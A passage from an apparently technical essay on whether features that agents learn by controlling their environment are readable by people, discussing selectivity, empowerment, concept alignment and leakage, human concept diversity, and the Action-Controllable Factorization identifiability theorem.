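| Diagonal | down-right, then up-right | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
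| Diagonal | down-right, then down-left | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last four columns give selectivity within each pair of features. With one step, each agent has higher selectivity on one pair than on the other. With two steps, both pairs reach 1 for both agents, so selectivity no longer determines the choice of axes. The diagonal agent needs its reverse moves to reach 1 on both pairs. With only (1, 1) and (1, −1), every step would increase *x*, so no policy of any length could change *y* by itself.

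Two corners of the board and the number of steps qualify the result. In the bottom left corner, *x* − *y* has its lowest value, which no other cell shares, so no route changes *x* + *y* alone, and the best score there is 1/2. The same is true in the top right corner. On a board with 121 positions, these two corners lower the average for *x* + *y* from 1 to 0.99. The board's shape therefore gives column and row a very small advantage. After exactly three straight pushes away from the edges, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* have both changed by an odd number, so neither has stayed the same and neither scores 1. An agent that can stop early or do nothing for a step avoids this restriction. The three-step policies of Thomas and colleagues could have used such a pause.

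With more steps, the features need not even be directions. Suppose each cell of a four-by-four board has a different label, made of two numbers from 1 to 4, and the labels are assigned at random. Wherever the square is, the straight agent can push it to another cell whose label has the same second number. Only the first number then changes overall, which scores 1, and the same works for the second number. A decoder can redraw the board from the labels because no two cells share one. There are about 21 trillion such labellings, and people could read very few of them. Most would probably be hard for a real network to compute, but that limit comes from the network, not from control.

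A designer can break the tie by favouring short policies. Suppose the score shrinks by a tenth for every step after the first. The straight agent's column and row still score 1, but its diagonals now score at most 0.9, and the reverse holds for the diagonal agent. I see no reason why a designer should not do this, so the multi-step example does not show that control always leaves the choice of axes open. But the axes chosen this way are still the ones that match each agent's own moves. The result also depends on what counts as a step. If the straight agent's controller sent two pushes in each time step, "right, then down" would be a single action and the tie would return.

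### Which way of dividing the world is natural

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) makes this dependence explicit by defining disentanglement in terms of transformations that change some properties of the world and leave others alone. In its example, an object moves in four directions on a grid and changes colour around a circle of hues. These transformations form a group, which splits into subgroups for horizontal movement, vertical movement and colour. A representation is disentangled with respect to such a split if each subgroup changes only its own part of the representation.

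The definition needs the words "with respect to" because the same group may split in several ways. Some splits mix colour with position, and the mathematics of the group often gives no reason to reject them. Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world determines a natural split, take a useful one as given, and leave finding it to later work. Even with the split fixed, their definition does not settle the axes within a part. The position axes can be rotated by any amount, and colour can be represented either as one hue or as amounts of red, green and blue.

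They suggest that an agent could learn useful distinctions by acting. Gravity, for example, could help it separate vertical from horizontal movement. This supports the hope for readable features, since gravity acts on people too and they have words for up and down. Agents and people under the same physics may well come to share some features. The flat board, however, has no such force to help an agent distinguish its columns.

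Rotations in three dimensions do not split into one subgroup per axis, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. The definition therefore puts all the rotations in a single part of the representation, even though a pilot would want to read roll, pitch and yaw as three numbers.

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, build on this definition and prove that still images are not enough to satisfy it. For any representation learned from unordered images, other worlds could have produced the same images while their transformations have different effects. An action might turn an object from red to green to blue in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. Their proof concerns an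 encoder together with a description of what each transformation does to the representation. The same encoder might therefore serve both worlds with a new description, whereas on the diagonal board the features themselves have to change.

Their experiments also distinguish what helps an agent from what helps a reader. On the board they used, an object that leaves at one edge returns at the opposite one. A variational autoencoder trained on still images recovered the object's column and row, up to scale, so the readable features came from a method that used no actions. The researchers then required each action to have a linear effect on the representation, which they expected to make later learning easier. They proved that this takes more than two numbers on such a board, and used four, a cosine and a sine for each coordinate. With twelve columns, column 3 becomes (0, 1) and column 4 becomes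 (−0.50, 0.87). Their results suggest that such representations make it easier to learn which action led from one observation to the next, but a person who wants to know the column has to convert a pair of numbers into an angle first.

### One lever that moves two things

The diagonal agent can separate column from row if it has time, but some agents can't separate two factors at all. Suppose each notch of a lever raises a gate by one unit and brightens a lamp by one unit, and the starting height and brightness vary between episodes. When the agent pulls the lever, the gate and the lamp each have a selectivity of 1/2. Their sum has a selectivity of 1, and pulling the lever never changes their difference. Longer policies don't help, because three notches up and one down still add two units to both.

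A person would describe this room by its gate and its lamp, because they have seen gates without lamps and will need to tell the two apart when the bulb burns out. Selectivity instead favours a feature for the sum of the two, and reconstruction then requires a second feature, such as their difference. The sum correctly represents what this agent can control, since the agent controls the gate and lamp as one thing.

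Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022) give a formal counterpart in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, which studies learners that look for the sparsest pattern of links between actions and factors. Suppose factors do not influence one another over time, and some action affects factor A but not factor B. Their theorem then guarantees, under further conditions, that A does not depend on the feature learned for B. The lever offers no such action. The theorem can thus be used to predict which factors may stay mixed before anyone tries to read the features. According to Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, a learner can typically separate an object's position from other objects, but cannot typically identify the axes that describe the position. A reader could then trust that some group of numbers concerns the ball, without knowing which of them, if any, is its column.

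### Controls finer than a person's concepts

A robot's actions are usually torques sent to each motor many times a second, rather than commands such as "left" and "right". A person watching sees the robot walk to a ball, though no single torque corresponds to walking. A feature for one joint's angle may be easy to name, but someone with a long list of such features would still struggle to say what the robot was doing.

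The same problem arises in research on empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of behaviour can carry about the state that follows. In the middle of the small board, one push by the straight agent has four distinguishable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, a push has three possible results (two moves and staying put), so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The diagonal agent also has 2 bits in the middle, so empowerment alone gives no reason to prefer either agent's axes.

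In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek states with high empowerment. They distinguish this from skill learning, in which an agent acquires many recognisable behaviours but does not look for better places to start them. Their method combines the two by using one policy to travel to a promising state and another to carry out skills from there.

In one environment, a simulated ant shares a closed arena with a ball. When the researchers measured empowerment over all 42 degrees of freedom, including joint angles and the positions of ant and ball, the ant walked to the centre of the arena and its skills spread out from there, without needing to touch the ball. When they measured it over the ball's position alone, the ant went to the ball and kicked it in different directions. The ant's body and motors were the same in both cases, so the researchers'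 choice of variables determined what it learned to control.

They made this choice because an agent can otherwise gain empowerment through what they call "controllable but meaningless variables". One version of their method did this with all 42 degrees of freedom. Its policies and the network that recognised its skills overfitted to small perturbations, which carried a lot of information but produced no meaningful behaviour. In Crafter, a survival game with tools and enemies, they counted only the agent's inventory because they did not want it to learn skills such as lowering its own health. They also tracked outside measures, such as the distance from ant to ball, since high information alone would not show that the behaviour was worthwhile. In each case, people supplied the concept that made the result easy to describe.

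A designer can also discourage tiny effects in general. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, a method whose objective favours large changes of state over minor variations. This should make the agent less likely to learn twitches that nobody would notice. But the designer still has to decide how to measure the size of a change, and people may have no word for a large change.

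### What an empowered agent can leave out

So far, the agent's features have differed from the reader's in how they divide up the world. They can also omit things that a person would notice at once. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, show this for agents trained to maximise empowerment, a term they use interchangeably with one kind of skill learning. They write the empowerment of a starting state *s*₀ as

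ℰ(*s*₀) = max *I*(*Z*; *S*⁺ | *s*₀),

where *Z* is the agent's choice of skill, *S*⁺ is the state after a random number of steps, *I* is mutual information, and the maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent chooses its skills.

To estimate this quantity, such methods train a discriminator, a network that receives the starting state and a later state and infers which skill the agent used. Bastankhah and colleagues give each state its own encoder, so the discriminator has the form

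*q*(*z* | *F*(*s*₀), *B*(*s*⁺)).

The forward representation, *F*, encodes where the agent started, and the backward representation, *B*, encodes where it was later. The analysis assumes an ideal discriminator and minimal representations. Two starting states then share a forward representation exactly when replacing one with the other never changes the inference about the skill. The same rule applies to later states and the backward representation.

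Under their Theorem 5.1, two starting states have the same forward representation if each action in either state has a matching action in the other, with the same probabilities for what follows. This is because every skill that the agent selects uses matching actions in the two states. A skill with mismatched actions would act as a blend of two consistent skills, and blends are harder to recognise from their results.

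The paper's example is a place in a maze that can have either of two wall colours. The agent can make the same moves with the same results in both, so the forward representation is the same. Someone reading that representation could tell where the agent can go next but not what colour the walls are, although the colour may be the first thing they would mention about the maze. The theorem also covers two versions of a game, one in which "A" makes a character jump and "B" makes it crouch, and one with the buttons swapped. A reader could not tell from the representation which version the agent was playing.

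The researchers count this as a merit because the agent does not have to relearn a skill such as "jump" in the second version. They tested a similar case in a maze with two rooms, where the same command moved the agent twice as far in one room as in the other. They adjusted the range of commands so that the same movements were possible in both. The difference between the representations of corresponding places dropped quickly in training and stayed low, though a person would presumably want to know which room the agent was in. The test went slightly beyond the theorem, which requires the results to be identical, because every state, including the later ones, contained the room number.

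By Proposition 5.2, two later states have the same backward representation if, from every starting point, either both are unreachable or each policy's chance of reaching one is the same multiple of its chance of reaching the other. This is because seeing one state is then exactly as informative about the policy as seeing the other.

In this example, a door is open half the time and locked otherwise, whatever the agent does. One skill takes the agent to the place beside the door with probability 0.8, another does so with probability 0.2, and the agent picks them equally often. An observer who finds the agent beside an open door compares the probabilities of that outcome under the two skills, 0.4 and 0.1, and infers a probability of 0.8 that the agent used the first skill. The numbers are the same for a locked door. If the door were open only a quarter of the time, the probabilities would be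 0.2 and 0.05 for an open door and 0.6 and 0.15 for a locked one, and the observer would still infer 0.8 in either case.

A reader of the backward representation therefore could not tell whether the door was locked. The forward representation does distinguish the two states, since an open door gives the agent more places to go. In the wall-colour example, the forward representation does not distinguish the two states, but the backward representation does, because different behaviour leads to each state.

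Ignoring the door is useful for control when the place beside it is a goal. If the same policies reach two goals, an agent can treat them as one goal in training. Bastankhah and colleagues also prove, under a smoothness condition, that distances between backward representations reflect differences in how policies reach the states. A policy learned for reaching one state should then also work for others with similar representations. In the paper's experiments, the agent also learns to ignore added noise, which suggests the same advantage.

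To check the asymmetry, the researchers solved a small example exactly. They measured the distance between two sets of inferred skill probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. Two states with the same future had a forward distance of 0 and an average backward distance of 2. Two other states, which the agent reached in the same ways, had a backward distance of 0 and an average forward distance of 1. When the researchers forced the first two states to also share a backward representation, empowerment at the starting state fell from 0.69 nats (one bit) to 0, because the agent's only effective choice there was between those two states and the discriminator could no longer distinguish them.

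Reading both representations would reveal the door and, in that example, the wall colour. But Proposition 5.7 states that even the two together can miss features that matter for control. The proof uses two states that the agent reaches in the same ways, each with three actions. One action always leads to place J and another always to place L. The third is a gamble that leads to J with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.5 from the second. An empowered agent never gambles, because the two certain actions produce more recognisable results. Both of its representations are therefore the same for the two states, so a person could not read the odds of the gamble from them.

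In some worlds, the representation loses nothing relevant to control. If the control-relevant part of the world is deterministic, and for any two of its states some starting point can reach both in a fixed number of steps, then backward representations trained for that number of steps distinguish all of its states. The researchers confirmed this in 50 random worlds with five states each. In a separate maze experiment, a linear formula fitted to the learned representation recovered the agent's two coordinates almost perfectly, but fitting it required already having those coordinates. The guarantee also doesn't extend to how states relate to each other. In the five-state worlds, every pair of states was at the maximum distance of 2, so the codes were all different but did not show which states were neighbours.

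## The case that readability has to come from people

Bastankhah and colleagues needed an agent's coordinates before they could find them in its representation. On a third view of readability, this dependence on people is unavoidable, because a feature is readable when it matches a concept that someone has or can learn, and facts about the data and the agent are not enough to establish that.

Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, gives an example from the stock market. Suppose the most independent factor behind share prices, and the best one for predicting them, is a mixture of public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates. A representation with a single feature for this mixture would be disentangled, but people would find three features easier to read because they already think about the news,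 consumers and the central bank separately. An agent with better controls could have separated the gate and the lamp that one lever moved together, but here the mixture is the true factor, so a learner would be right to represent it as one feature.

In a stranger example, every pixel of a video changes its hue in proportion to the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled representation would follow that rule, but Whitney thinks people would find a table of English object names and colour changes easier to understand. He concludes that disentanglement and interpretability go together only when the data resemble human experience. The two often go together in sight and hearing, because people are good at working out what produced a scene, and this makes a square on a board an easy case.

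Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, conclude that researchers should give a model a set of predefined concepts. They call a feature *z* fully interpretable with respect to a concept *y* if

*I*(*z*; *y*) = *H*(*z*) = *H*(*y*),

where *I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value. On the four-column board, the feature *x* carries exactly the column's two bits, so it meets the definition, while *x* + *y* mixes in the row and fails. But the shuffled feature also passes, because the equation requires only that each value correspond to exactly one column. The definition excludes mixtures of concepts, but it accepts codes that a person would have to memorise.

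### Matching features to a person's concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish the factors that produce an observation, the features a machine computes from it, and the concepts a particular person uses to describe it. The person's concepts may differ from the true factors. For example, biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know little about them and judge ripeness by redness. A colour-blind person can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that helped produce a picture. Most work on disentanglement tries to recover the true factors, whereas Marconato and colleagues want features that match the person's concepts.

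To explain what a match is, they imagine a person who has one knob for each concept and a display of the machine's features. The person turns the "column" knob and watches the display. If they can work out which feature follows the knob, they can call that feature "column" too. Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer, and they call a representation aligned when it meets conditions that make name transfer possible. In the simplest case, where each concept can change without the others, a feature *m* that follows a concept *g* has the form

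*m* = *μ*(*g*, *n*),

where *n* is random noise that has nothing to do with the other concepts. Changing anything else in the world while *g* stays fixed must not affect the feature. As *g* increases, the feature must also, on average, always rise or always fall. Every concept that the person wants to read needs at least one such feature.

| Feature on the four-column board | Follows the column alone? | Rises or falls steadily with the column? | Aligned with the column? | Fully interpretable by Do and Tran's definition? |
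|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward position, *x* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leftward position, 5 − *x* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shuffled column (3, 1, 4, 2) | yes | no | no | yes |
| *x* + *y* | no | yes, within any one row | no | no |

Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to each feature following only one concept. Alignment is stricter because it also requires each feature to rise or fall steadily with its concept. The definition of alignment permits the opposite pairs of features from the first grid experiment, since a reader can trace both features in a pair back to the same concept. For someone who thinks in columns and rows, the learned features came close to alignment without any labels.

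For concepts that don't fit this simple case, Marconato and colleagues match a block of features to a block of concepts. They require the map between the blocks to be invertible and simple enough for the person to predict its results. The diagonal agent's two features could form a block for position, because a rotation followed by rescaling is one of their examples of an acceptable map. A map that bends the plane might be too hard to follow even if it loses no information. They also advise against putting the shape of a nose and the colour of the sky in one block. They concede that what a person can follow depends on that person's knowledge and mental limits, so researchers would have to run user studies to find out.

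Concepts can also affect one another. People know that heating metal changes its colour, so they expect a colour feature to change when a temperature feature does. Selectivity penalises this. If an agent heats the metal and the two features change by equal amounts, the temperature feature has a selectivity of only 1/2. Training could raise the score by making the temperature feature respond more strongly and the colour feature more weakly, or by replacing the colour feature with one that heating doesn't change. The replacement might be hard to name, in which case the pressure towards independent control would make the features harder to read.

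### Concept leakage

A network trained on labels to predict "has fur" should end up with a feature for fur, but that feature may also carry information about something else, which is called concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues discuss a model that has to distinguish cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which don't help because both animals have them.

Suppose the fur feature is 0.9 for every cat and 0.8 for every dog. A person would read both values as "has fur", and the feature would match every fur label. But a program given only this number could always tell cats from dogs. Marconato and colleagues measure leakage as the average log-likelihood of the best prediction from the features, minus that of the best prediction without them. If cats and dogs are equally common, the best prediction without the feature gives each a probability of 1/2, so the log-likelihood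 is log₂ ½ = −1. With the feature, the prediction is certain and the log-likelihood is 0. The leakage is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common animals. An explanation that the model answered "cat" because the animal has fur would then mislead the reader.

Aligned features cannot leak in this way. An aligned fur feature must stay the same when a cat is replaced with an equally furry dog, but here the fur feature falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Checking features against labels would not reveal this problem.

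Their other example uses dSprites, a data set of white shapes on a black background. An encoder learns "shape" and "size" from complete labels while every training shape sits in the centre. It is then given shapes near the top right or bottom left corner. If a classifier can tell which corner a shape is near using only the shape and size features, then position has leaked into them. Marconato and colleagues report that such leaks occur in practice even when people have labelled every concept. Shape and size labels for centred images can't reveal this leak. An agent that could push the shapes around during training could detect it, because a push would change the size feature along with the position and lower the selectivity of the position feature.

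### Whose concepts?

Marconato and colleagues define alignment for one particular person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and mean nothing to the patient. If people differed this much about everything, researchers would need a new set of labels for each reader.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people differ in their understanding of common words. They recruited 1,799 people, half for questions about animals and half for questions about US politicians. Each participant received one target, such as "finch", and judged which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. Participants answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, so most of their answers were not guesses.

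The researchers then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical model that adds a group only when the answers justify it. They found 5 to 13 groups per animal and 9 to 19 per politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was about 14 to 70 percent for animals and 13 to 33 percent for politicians. Participants typically expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether words such as "slippery" applied to a target, gave similar numbers of groups. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

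Despite these results, people might still agree on a feature's name. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same finches. Some disagreement about seals may also come from different ideas of "graceful". However, *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate, notes that similar answers do not guarantee identical concepts, so two readers who both call a feature "size" might expect different things from it.

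People's concepts probably differ less for things that an agent can push. In a review of earlier research, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) report in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* that people's concepts vary less when they are based in perception, and more when they are abstract or social. People also agree most at a middle level of generality, on "apple" rather than "fruit" or "Granny Smith". An agent that learns by moving objects would therefore tend to find features where people's concepts differ least. This advantage comes from the kind of world the agent acts in and does not depend on selectivity.

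Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people for short definitions of concepts and compared the texts numerically. Using the definitions, they correctly predicted 63.0 percent of participants' judgements about what a concept covers. Guessing would have given 50 percent, and because participants were inconsistent, the highest achievable accuracy was 89.3 percent. Even a written definition seems to convey only part of what a person means, and a one-word label presumably conveys less.

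Marconato and colleagues think communication can work without perfect alignment. People often understand each other despite small differences in meaning, and only the concepts that appear in an explanation have to match. To understand why a model called an apple ripe, a reader has to share the model's concept of "red", but not its concept of "blue".

### Simplicity and locality instead of labels

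If many people share some habits of dividing up a scene, a designer could build those habits into training without asking anyone for labels. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, propose two such habits. People find a feature easier to interpret when it changes the same limited area of a picture each time, as fringe length changes only the upper part of a face, and when the change is visually simple.

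To measure simplicity, Zhu and colleagues change one feature in small steps, draw the picture after each step, and add up the visual differences between neighbouring pictures. In one test, they started with one feature for wall colour and another for floor colour, then rotated the two axes together. The features stayed statistically independent, but the total visual difference had local minima where each axis again changed only one colour. In this example, at least, simplicity provided the preference that a learner needs according to the impossibility theorem.

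They then used the same measure to rank 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites, and compared the ranking with those from four scores that use the true factors. The rank correlations were only 0.15 to 0.49, partly because a model can look simple by leaving factors out. When they kept only models with more than four active features, the correlations rose to between 0.45 and 0.72. That cutoff suits dSprites, which has five factors, but in a new world someone would have to guess the number of factors. The test also didn't measure whether people could read the features, only whether the measure agreed with other scores.

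The visual differences came from VGG16, an image-recognition network trained on pictures people had labelled. Human judgements therefore entered the method indirectly, along with the network's biases. In a set of face images, the feature for colour saturation got a very low score because the network responds more to changes in what a picture shows than to changes in its colour.

Counting changed pixels on the small board, instead of using a network, gives a rough idea of when simplicity helps. Moving the 2-by-2 square one cell to the right changes four pixels. Moving it one cell diagonally changes six over a distance of 1.41, or 4.24 per unit of distance. Simplicity therefore favours column and row, whichever moves the agent has. If the object is a single pixel, any move changes two pixels, so a diagonal move changes only 1.41 per unit of distance, and the same rule favours the diagonals.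 People would describe both objects by column and row, so the rule gives the readable answer only for the square, and it does so because of the square's shape.

Locality also has exceptions. Zhu and colleagues say it does not hold on dSprites, where adding it lowered their model's disentanglement score from 83.5 to 81.5, a small difference compared with the spread between runs. Locality would also count against the light switch in the 2017 papers, which is easy to name even though it changes nearly every pixel. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot learn some of a person's preferences without labels, such as whether to describe colour by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness.

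### Learning from control first, naming afterwards

The two approaches can be combined. An agent could first learn features from control. A person could then watch its policies and name each feature, merge it with another, or reject it. On the small board, the person would merge "left" and "right" into "column".

The number of labels this takes depends on how orderly the learned features are. The diagonal agent's features are linear functions of column and row, so three labelled positions that don't lie on one line are enough to convert them. With the randomly assigned cell labels described earlier, a person would have to identify 15 of the 16 cells. Marconato and colleagues estimate that, for ℓ independent yes-or-no concepts, a representation that contains them in a scrambled but invertible form may need up to 2^ℓ examples, while an aligned one needs a number proportional to ℓ. For 20 concepts,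 that is up to about a million examples versus a few dozen. Learning from control could greatly reduce the number of labels needed if it brings the features close to alignment.

Naming can rearrange the information in a representation but cannot add to it. In the lever example, the features for the sum and difference of gate and lamp contain both values, so a few labelled examples would separate the two values. But if an agent's forward representation omits the colour of the walls, labels cannot recover it from that representation.

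Recent work on concept bottleneck models uses parts of this procedure. These models first predict a list of named concepts and then compute their answer from that list alone. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes concepts learned without labels, which 72 users then tried to name from sets of images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) starts from features of an already trained network and merges those whose proposed names mean almost the same thing. It treats each remaining name as a hypothesis and uses the 25 images that activate the feature most strongly as a further reference for labelling data. For agents, *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes algorithms for choosing the concepts most useful for decisions, so that people have less to design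 by hand.

### What labels cost and what they miss

Labels are expensive when they require expertise. Crowd workers can label a red square, but not most medical images. Collecting labels from the internet or from language models is cheaper, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these labels may omit a necessary concept or mix several people's meanings. They suggest training the model on these general labels first, then adjusting it with a few labels from the intended reader.

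People can also supply only the labels expected to improve a model most. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies this to models that predict which of two responses people will prefer. It reports that the method learned concepts from fewer labels than the baselines, without making the predictions worse. However, its concepts include helpfulness and correctness. People may disagree more about what counts as helpful than about how to label finches, and using fewer labels does not help decide whose labels to use.

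Even a complete set of labels can miss a concept that nobody thought to list. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. At the equator of a globe with radius 1, both distances along the surface are 1.57. If the traveller digs down by 0.1 and measures along the smaller sphere at that depth, both are 1.41. Without the concept of depth, the traveller cannot make sense of both distances shrinking together.

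Parisini and colleagues look for such contradictions by comparing a model's labelled concepts with features learned without labels. They call two labelled concepts and an unlabelled feature "frustrated" when the signs of their relationships conflict. Here each distance falls as depth increases, which suggests that they should rise and fall together, but on the surface they move in opposite directions. In 50 simulations of each world, their frustration score was higher on the round Earth than on the flat one when they weighted the features by their effect on the prediction task. An unweighted version did not reliably distinguish the two. A high score indicates that the list of concepts is incomplete, but a person still has to work out that the missing concept is depth.

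This makes it risky to reject a feature just because it has no name. The agent may rely on it, and an explanation that left it out would then be wrong, even if every word were familiar. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend inventing words for such cases that are general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a first test, they gave a language model new words for the length and variety of its responses, and used them to control its output. People already understood length and variety, so the test does not show whether people can learn a concept that a machine formed on its own.

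## When control provably recovers the true factors

A feature is easier for a person to name if it doesn't mix several factors. The 2017 and 2018 experiments suggested that an agent can find unmixed features on a small board by measuring what it controls. Since then, researchers have looked for identifiability results, which are proofs that any representation meeting stated conditions matches the true factors, up to stated transformations. Such a proof also covers worlds that nobody has tested, as long as they meet its conditions.

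*From Pixels to Factors*, by Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (preprint 2025; *Reinforcement Learning Journal* 2026), gives a proof for independently controllable factors and a method for learning them, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF). The researchers say that the work of Thomas and colleagues is perhaps the most similar to theirs, but that it had limited success in aligning features with the true coordinates of a grid.

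### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Their desk lamp has separate switches for power and colour, but it occasionally flickers on or changes between warm and cold light when nobody touches it. A colour change just after someone presses the power switch therefore doesn't show that the switch controls colour. To find out, the agent needs to know how often the colour changes anyway, which it can learn by taking a no-op action (doing nothing).

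Suppose the lamp is off and warm. In one time step, it turns on by itself with probability 0.02 and changes colour by itself with probability 0.05. Pressing the power switch raises the chance of turning on to 0.98 and doesn't affect the colour. These numbers, which are only an illustration, give four possible results:

| Lamp afterwards | Probability after pressing the power switch | Probability after doing nothing | Ratio |
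|---|---|---|---|
| On, warm | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | 49 |
| On, cold | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 49 |
| Off, warm | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | 0.02 |
| Off, cold | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 0.02 |

The ratio depends on whether the lamp is on but not on its colour, because the probability of each colour is the same in both columns and cancels.

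The general argument assumes that the probability of the next state is a product with one term for each factor, and that an action changes only the terms of the factors it affects. Let *s* be the current state, *s*′ the next one and *a*₀ the no-op. If action *a* affects only factor *j*, all the other terms cancel:

*T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) / *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₀) = *T*(*s*′ⱼ | *s*, *a*) / *T*(*s*′ⱼ | *s*, *a*₀).

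The agent receives images, so a probability density over factors must be converted into one over images. The conversion multiplies the density by a term for how much the mapping from factors to images stretches or squeezes the space at that point. This term depends on the next image but not on the action, so it also cancels. The ratio that the agent estimates from images therefore equals the ratio for the true factors, even though the agent knows neither the factors nor how they produce the images.

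Selectivity has no such protection against chance events. If the lamp's colour changes by chance while the agent presses the power switch, the change counts in the denominator and lowers the power feature's score. The ratio also doesn't help with actions that always affect two factors together. For the lever that raises a gate and brightens a lamp, the ratio depends on both the gate and the lamp.

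### Training without redrawing the picture

ACF has an encoder but no decoder, so it never has to reconstruct an image. For each feature *i*, a network called an energy function gives a score *Eᵢ*(*z*′ᵢ, *a*, *z*) to each possible next value *z*′ᵢ, given the current representation *z* and the action *a*. More probable values get higher scores, and adding the scores of all the features corresponds to multiplying their probabilities. From recorded steps, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation, training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

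- The inverse loss is low if the scores predict which action led from one representation to the next (inverse dynamics).
- The forward loss is low if the scores pick out the true next representation from a batch that also contains others.
- The ratio loss trains one yes-or-no classifier for each action except the no-op. The classifier adds up *Eᵢ*(*z*′ᵢ, *a*, *z*) − *Eᵢ*(*z*′ᵢ, *a*₀, *z*) over the features, which estimates the logarithm of the ratio, and predicts whether the step came from action *a*. Steps from the other actions serve as counterexamples.
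- The policy loss trains a network to estimate how often each action occurred in each state of the data, so that the classifiers can correct for common and rare actions.

The inverse and forward losses make the representation keep the information needed to predict what actions do. They don't determine its axes, because rotating the representation preserves that information. The ratio loss is designed to determine the axes.

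### The theorem and its four conditions

The theorem assumes that the encoder is smooth and invertible. Its other conditions are, in plain words:

1. The true states form a connected, continuous space, and states correspond to observations one to one and smoothly.
2. For every factor, some action has an effect on it that differs from what would have happened anyway.
3. The energy functions have learned the correct probabilities for each feature.
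4. For each action, the difference between its scores and the no-op's scores varies with at most one feature.

It then concludes that each feature is a smooth, invertible function of a single factor.

To see why, suppose that pushing right affects only the column, so the true ratio varies only with the column. By condition 4, the learned ratio varies with only one feature. That feature must depend on the column alone, because if it also depended on the row, the ratio would vary with the row too. The proof repeats this for the other factors, using actions that each affect just one of them. It then shows that each feature follows the same factor in every state. The rates at which features change with factors are continuous, so a feature can't switch from the column to the row as the state moves through a connected space.

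A small calculation shows how much depends on condition 4. Imagine a square that can be at any point of a large board. Its next position varies randomly around its current one, following a bell curve of width 1 in each direction, and a push to the right adds 1 to the expected column. The logarithm of the ratio is then

(*x*′ − *x*) − ½,

which varies only with the new column, *x*′. For the features turned by 45 degrees, *x*′ = (*u*′ − *v*′)/√2, so the same logarithm varies with both *u*′ and *v*′. Condition 4 thus rules out the turned features.

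The losses do not rule out turned features in this example. One energy function can supply *u*′/√2 and the other −*v*′/√2, and their sum gives the classifier exactly the right ratio. Away from the edges of the board, the classifiers perform equally well with straight and turned features.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the ratio loss encourages sparse solutions, because each classifier has to distinguish its action from all the others and would lose accuracy by sharing a feature. They do not claim to have proved that training produces such solutions. On the board just described, however, sharing a feature does not reduce accuracy, so a preference for straight axes would have to come from something else, such as the board's edges or the way training proceeds. Condition 4 involves only the learned scores and features, so a reader of a trained model could check it without knowing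 the true factors, by counting how many features each action's ratio depends on.

### Results in four small worlds

The researchers tested ACF on 32-by-32-pixel images from four environments. In Grid2D, an agent moves in four directions through a continuous space. In FourRooms, the agent can also turn, so the effect of "forward" depends on which way it faces. Taxi has a taxi and a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid, and DoorKey has a key and a door that the agent can open. Each experiment used five random seeds and 150,000 steps, collected to cover the possible states and actions.

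They compared ACF with three other methods. Like ACF, generalized contrastive learning (GCL) learns by distinguishing real data from mismatched data. Disentanglement via mechanism sparsity (DMS), which Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, penalises links between actions and factors and links between factors. Markov state abstractions use inverse and forward losses and are not designed to disentangle factors.

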